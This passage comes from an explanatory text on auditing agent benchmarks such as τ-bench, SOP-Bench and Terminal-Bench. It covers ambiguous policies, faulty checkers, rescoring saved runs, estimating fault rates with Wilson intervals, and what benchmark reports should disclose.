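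Removing the seven tasks raises GPT-5's score from 60.0% to 64.5%, Kimi-K2-Thinking's from 47.5% to 48.3%, and Mistral-Large-3's from 40.0% to 40.7%. The ranking stays the same, but GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points. These differences come from only 28 runs per model on those tasks, and ambiguity did not cause all of the failures. At least seven of Kimi's 16 failures were runs that stopped because of tool errors or missing data.

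Sierra, which develops τ-bench, has since released τ³-bench, with what it describes as community-driven fixes to the older tasks. Cao compared the files and found changes in 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven affected ones. If Sierra had chosen the 29 at random, the chance of including all seven would be 1.6%. The overlap is good evidence that something was wrong with the seven tasks, but not that the policy was to blame, since any audit is likely to pick out tasks that agents often fail.

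Sierra left the policies unchanged and resolved the same ambiguity in two tasks in opposite ways. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights but allows any customer to upgrade to a better cabin. It doesn't specify whether the flights can be changed after an upgrade. In task 32, the customer now asks for an upgrade followed by a flight change, and the agent is expected to do both. In task 45, the customer refuses any upgrade, so the agent never has to decide whether an upgrade would make the flight change allowed.

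### Repairing the policy, the request or the expected answer

Auditors disagree about which part of an item to repair. In *PolicyBank*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026) treat the expected answer as the true requirement and the written policy as a flawed description of it. They study whether agents can learn the true requirement from feedback, and acknowledge that the usual fix in a benchmark would be to correct the answer instead. Their reading is reasonable because a company's written policy can fail to express what the company wants.

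The certificate clause has received four different treatments.

| Source | Diagnosis | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues | The expected answer breaks the policy | Exclude the task |
| Sierra | The expected action is incorrect | Expect no certificate, and make clear that the customer wants no change |
| Cao | The clause has two defensible readings | Rewrite the policy to require a change or cancellation first |
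| Choi and colleagues | The policy misstates the requirement | Rewrite the policy so that compensation doesn't depend on a change |

Cao and Choi et al. would both rewrite the policy, but in opposite directions. They also disagree about a task in which a customer wants to cancel an insured flight after a change of plans. The policy allows a refund only for health or weather reasons, but the expected answer is to cancel. Cao considers that answer wrong under any reading. Choi et al. instead extend the insurance to cover other unforeseen circumstances.

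Cao argues for changing the policy because one clear sentence settles every current and future task, whereas separate repairs can contradict one another. Cao would tell agents not to propose the cabin upgrade as a way around a restriction unless the customer explicitly asks. This would produce the expected result in both tasks 32 and 45.

But the policy is part of the input for every airline task, so changing it means rerunning the models on all 50 tasks and checking all 50 expected answers. Changing a request affects only one task, and changing an expected answer requires no new runs. These narrower repairs are therefore tempting, especially for a benchmark with many published results.

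Changing the policy can also make a benchmark consistent without making it correct. In SOP-Bench, a test of agents on business procedures, nine of 200 expected decisions about referral abuse disagreed with the written rule, and two more cases were ties. The maintainers changed the rule and kept the answers, and all 200 then agreed. They called this a clarification, but it changed the required action for one account from none to closure. The agreement doesn't prove that the new rule is what the authors originally intended.

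The choice is usually easier for a generated constraint, because its wording often appears in only one item. If the wording has only one reasonable reading and the checker uses another, the auditor should correct the checker. If the wording is ambiguous, the auditor can rewrite it, or accept either reading if the models' old runs must remain usable. A constraint from a shared template, like a company policy, can affect many items. Correcting the template and regenerating every affected item avoids the kind of inconsistency found between tasks 32 and 45.

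### Which old runs can be rescored

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, November 2026) audits nine benchmarks that test decisions under written rules. It distinguishes repairs by whether they change the model's input. If the policy, question and case stay the same, the auditor can rescore the saved responses with a corrected answer or checker. Restoring missing text or changing the question requires new responses.

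They rescored saved responses from three models on three of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Correction | Haiku 5.5 | GPT6 Luna | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RuleArena Tax (300 cases) | 27 expected answers | 209 → 224 | 241 → 261 | 195 → 220 |
| LegalBench SARA (96 cases) | Checker | 8 → 91 | 9 → 87 | 8 → 88 |
| ConditionalQA (285 questions) | Treatment of missing answers | 58.6% → 58.6% | 52.3% → 47.9% | 58.0% → 47.2% |

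In RuleArena Tax, the program that calculated the expected answers let one subtotal fall below zero, although the tax form sets a minimum of zero. Correcting this error left the ranking unchanged but reduced the gap between Haiku and Gemma from 14 cases to four.

LegalBench's checker deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as almost 26 million dollars. It also rejected every answer when the correct amount was zero. Correcting the checker raised every model's score by more than 80 percentage points, and Luna, which had led by a single case, came last.

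ConditionalQA's official scoring program left out questions for which a model had submitted no usable answer. Counting these as zero put Luna ahead of Gemma. It also lowered scores, so an auditor shouldn't assume that fixing a benchmark always raises them.

Xiao and Cai chose the benchmarks deliberately and kept one response per question, so their results do not give an error rate for such benchmarks or a reliable ranking of the models. But because they rescored the same responses, random variation between runs cannot have caused the changes.

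When a repair changes the input, its effect can differ between models, so the new scores can't be predicted by adjusting the old ones. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, gives models some amounts as steps already solved. Xiao and Cai wrote an amended version of one task and generated new responses with both the original and the corrected amounts. With the corrected amounts, Haiku's correct answers rose from 50 to 68 out of 69 and Luna's rose from 66 to 68, while Gemma's fell from 65 to 64.

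A repaired checker needs to be tested on cases with known answers, just as a new one does. In a banking extension of τ-bench, the database comparison originally included a log of tool calls, so an agent failed if it made a harmless extra look-up. After the repair, Xiao and Cai replayed a correct solution with an extra look-up and confirmed that it passed. They also confirmed that a run without the required account opening still failed.

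### Sampling the remaining items

An audit that checks only tasks with extreme pass rates will miss many faults. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues also looked at 555 proposed tasks that never entered Terminal-Bench. Agents passed tasks with ambiguous instructions 17% of the time on average, so sorting by pass rate would find many of these. But they passed tasks with an easily defeated checker 41% of the time on average, which looks like moderate difficulty.

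A checker that is looser than the instructions can hide a broken constraint even when many agents pass. In one WorkArena++ scheduling task, the instructions allow a gap of at most one hour between consecutive requests, but the checker allows 24 hours. Xiao and Cai showed that a schedule with a two-hour gap passes. Agents that keep to the one-hour limit also pass, so the results alone don't reveal the fault.

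A program can check every item for some of these faults. Xiao and Cai searched for identical inputs with different expected answers in PolicyGuardBench, where a model must judge whether an agent's actions broke a rule. They found 60 groups of such inputs in the test set. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same input must therefore disagree with at least 61 of the 11,545 expected answers. The search can't show which of the conflicting answers are wrong.

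For other faults, the auditor needs a random sample. Suppose that a benchmark has 2,000 items, and that reviewers examine 200 chosen at random and find 14 faults. The estimated fault rate, p̂, is 14/200, or 7%. A suitable 95% interval for a small percentage is the Wilson interval:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 200 and z = 1.96, this gives 4.2% to 11.4%, or about 84 to 228 faulty items in the whole benchmark.

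The effect on a score depends on what the faults do. For a model with a reported score of 62%, the earlier distortion formulas give these scores on the valid items:

| Fault rate | Every faulty item is impossible | Every faulty item is a free point |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2% | 64.7% | 60.3% |
| 7% | 66.7% | 59.1% |
| 11.4% | 70.0% | 57.1% |

Without knowing the types of fault, the auditor can conclude only that the model's score on valid items is probably between 57% and 70%. The reviewers can narrow this range by recording the effect of each fault. If ten of the 14 faults make an item impossible and four give a free point, the estimated score is (0.62 − 0.02) / 0.93, or 64.5%. Varying the fault rate across its interval, with the same mixture of faults, gives a range of 63.5% to 66.3%. The true uncertainty is greater because 14 faults are too few to establish the mixture precisely.

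Reviewers also miss faults. If they find only 80% of them, as Amazon's reviewers did when measured against the audit by Kirgis and colleagues, the 14 faults found imply a total of about 17 or 18, and a fault rate of nearly 9%. Even if reviewers find no faults in 200 items, the true rate could be about 1.5%.

This calculation should exclude faults found in the earlier, targeted steps. In Terminal-Bench, 26 of the 125 tasks that no agent passed (21%) had an identified fault, but applying that rate to the whole benchmark would be wrong because those tasks were the most suspicious. If the auditor has already examined the extremes, the random sample should come from the remaining items. The total is the number of faults found at the extremes plus the estimate for the rest.

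A random sample is an inefficient way to compare two models. Suppose a second model scores 58%, passing 80 fewer items than the first. The first passes 180 items that the second fails, and the second passes 100 that the first fails. If the auditor removes faulty items instead of repairing them, only faults among these 280 items can change the 80-item difference. Checking all 280 would show whether the first model still leads on this benchmark without the faulty items, whereas a random sample of 200 would include only about 28 of these items.

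### What a benchmark report should disclose

Zhu and colleagues' Agentic Benchmark Checklist, from 2025, has 13 items on reporting. They ask benchmark builders to:

- publish the data and the evaluation code;
- take measures against contamination, where models have seen the test items in training;
- state which capability the benchmark tests and why the items measure it;
- describe known flaws, the efforts to reduce them, and their effect on scores, in numbers where possible;
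- report statistical significance, explain how to interpret the results, and include suitable baselines.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that builders who can't remove a flaw estimate its effect from a sample. None of the ten benchmarks they assessed met every reporting criterion, and builders did not acknowledge design or implementation weaknesses in eight of them.

The later audits suggest more specific disclosures. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend that builders report, for items that no model passes, whether the reference solution passes, whether an empty solution fails, and whether the agents' failures involved the intended difficulty. Cao recommends separate scores for items with and without ambiguous rules. Xiao and Cai want anyone reporting a score that excludes items to give both the original and remaining item counts. Kirgis and colleagues call for releasing traces, with restricted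 access where necessary, and for a public register of each benchmark's known faults.

A benchmark with generated constraints should also disclose which models wrote, filtered and judged its items, how many items have a witness run, and how scores vary with the number of constraints.

For the example with 2,000 items, a disclosure might read: "Version 1.0 has 2,000 items, and the reported score is 62%. Reviewers found faults in 14 of 200 randomly sampled items (7%, 95% interval 4.2% to 11.4%). Ten of the faults made the item impossible and four gave a free point. The estimated score on valid items is 64.5%." After a repair, the builder should publish a new version number and keep the old scores available, so readers can tell an improvement in the model from a correction to the benchmark.
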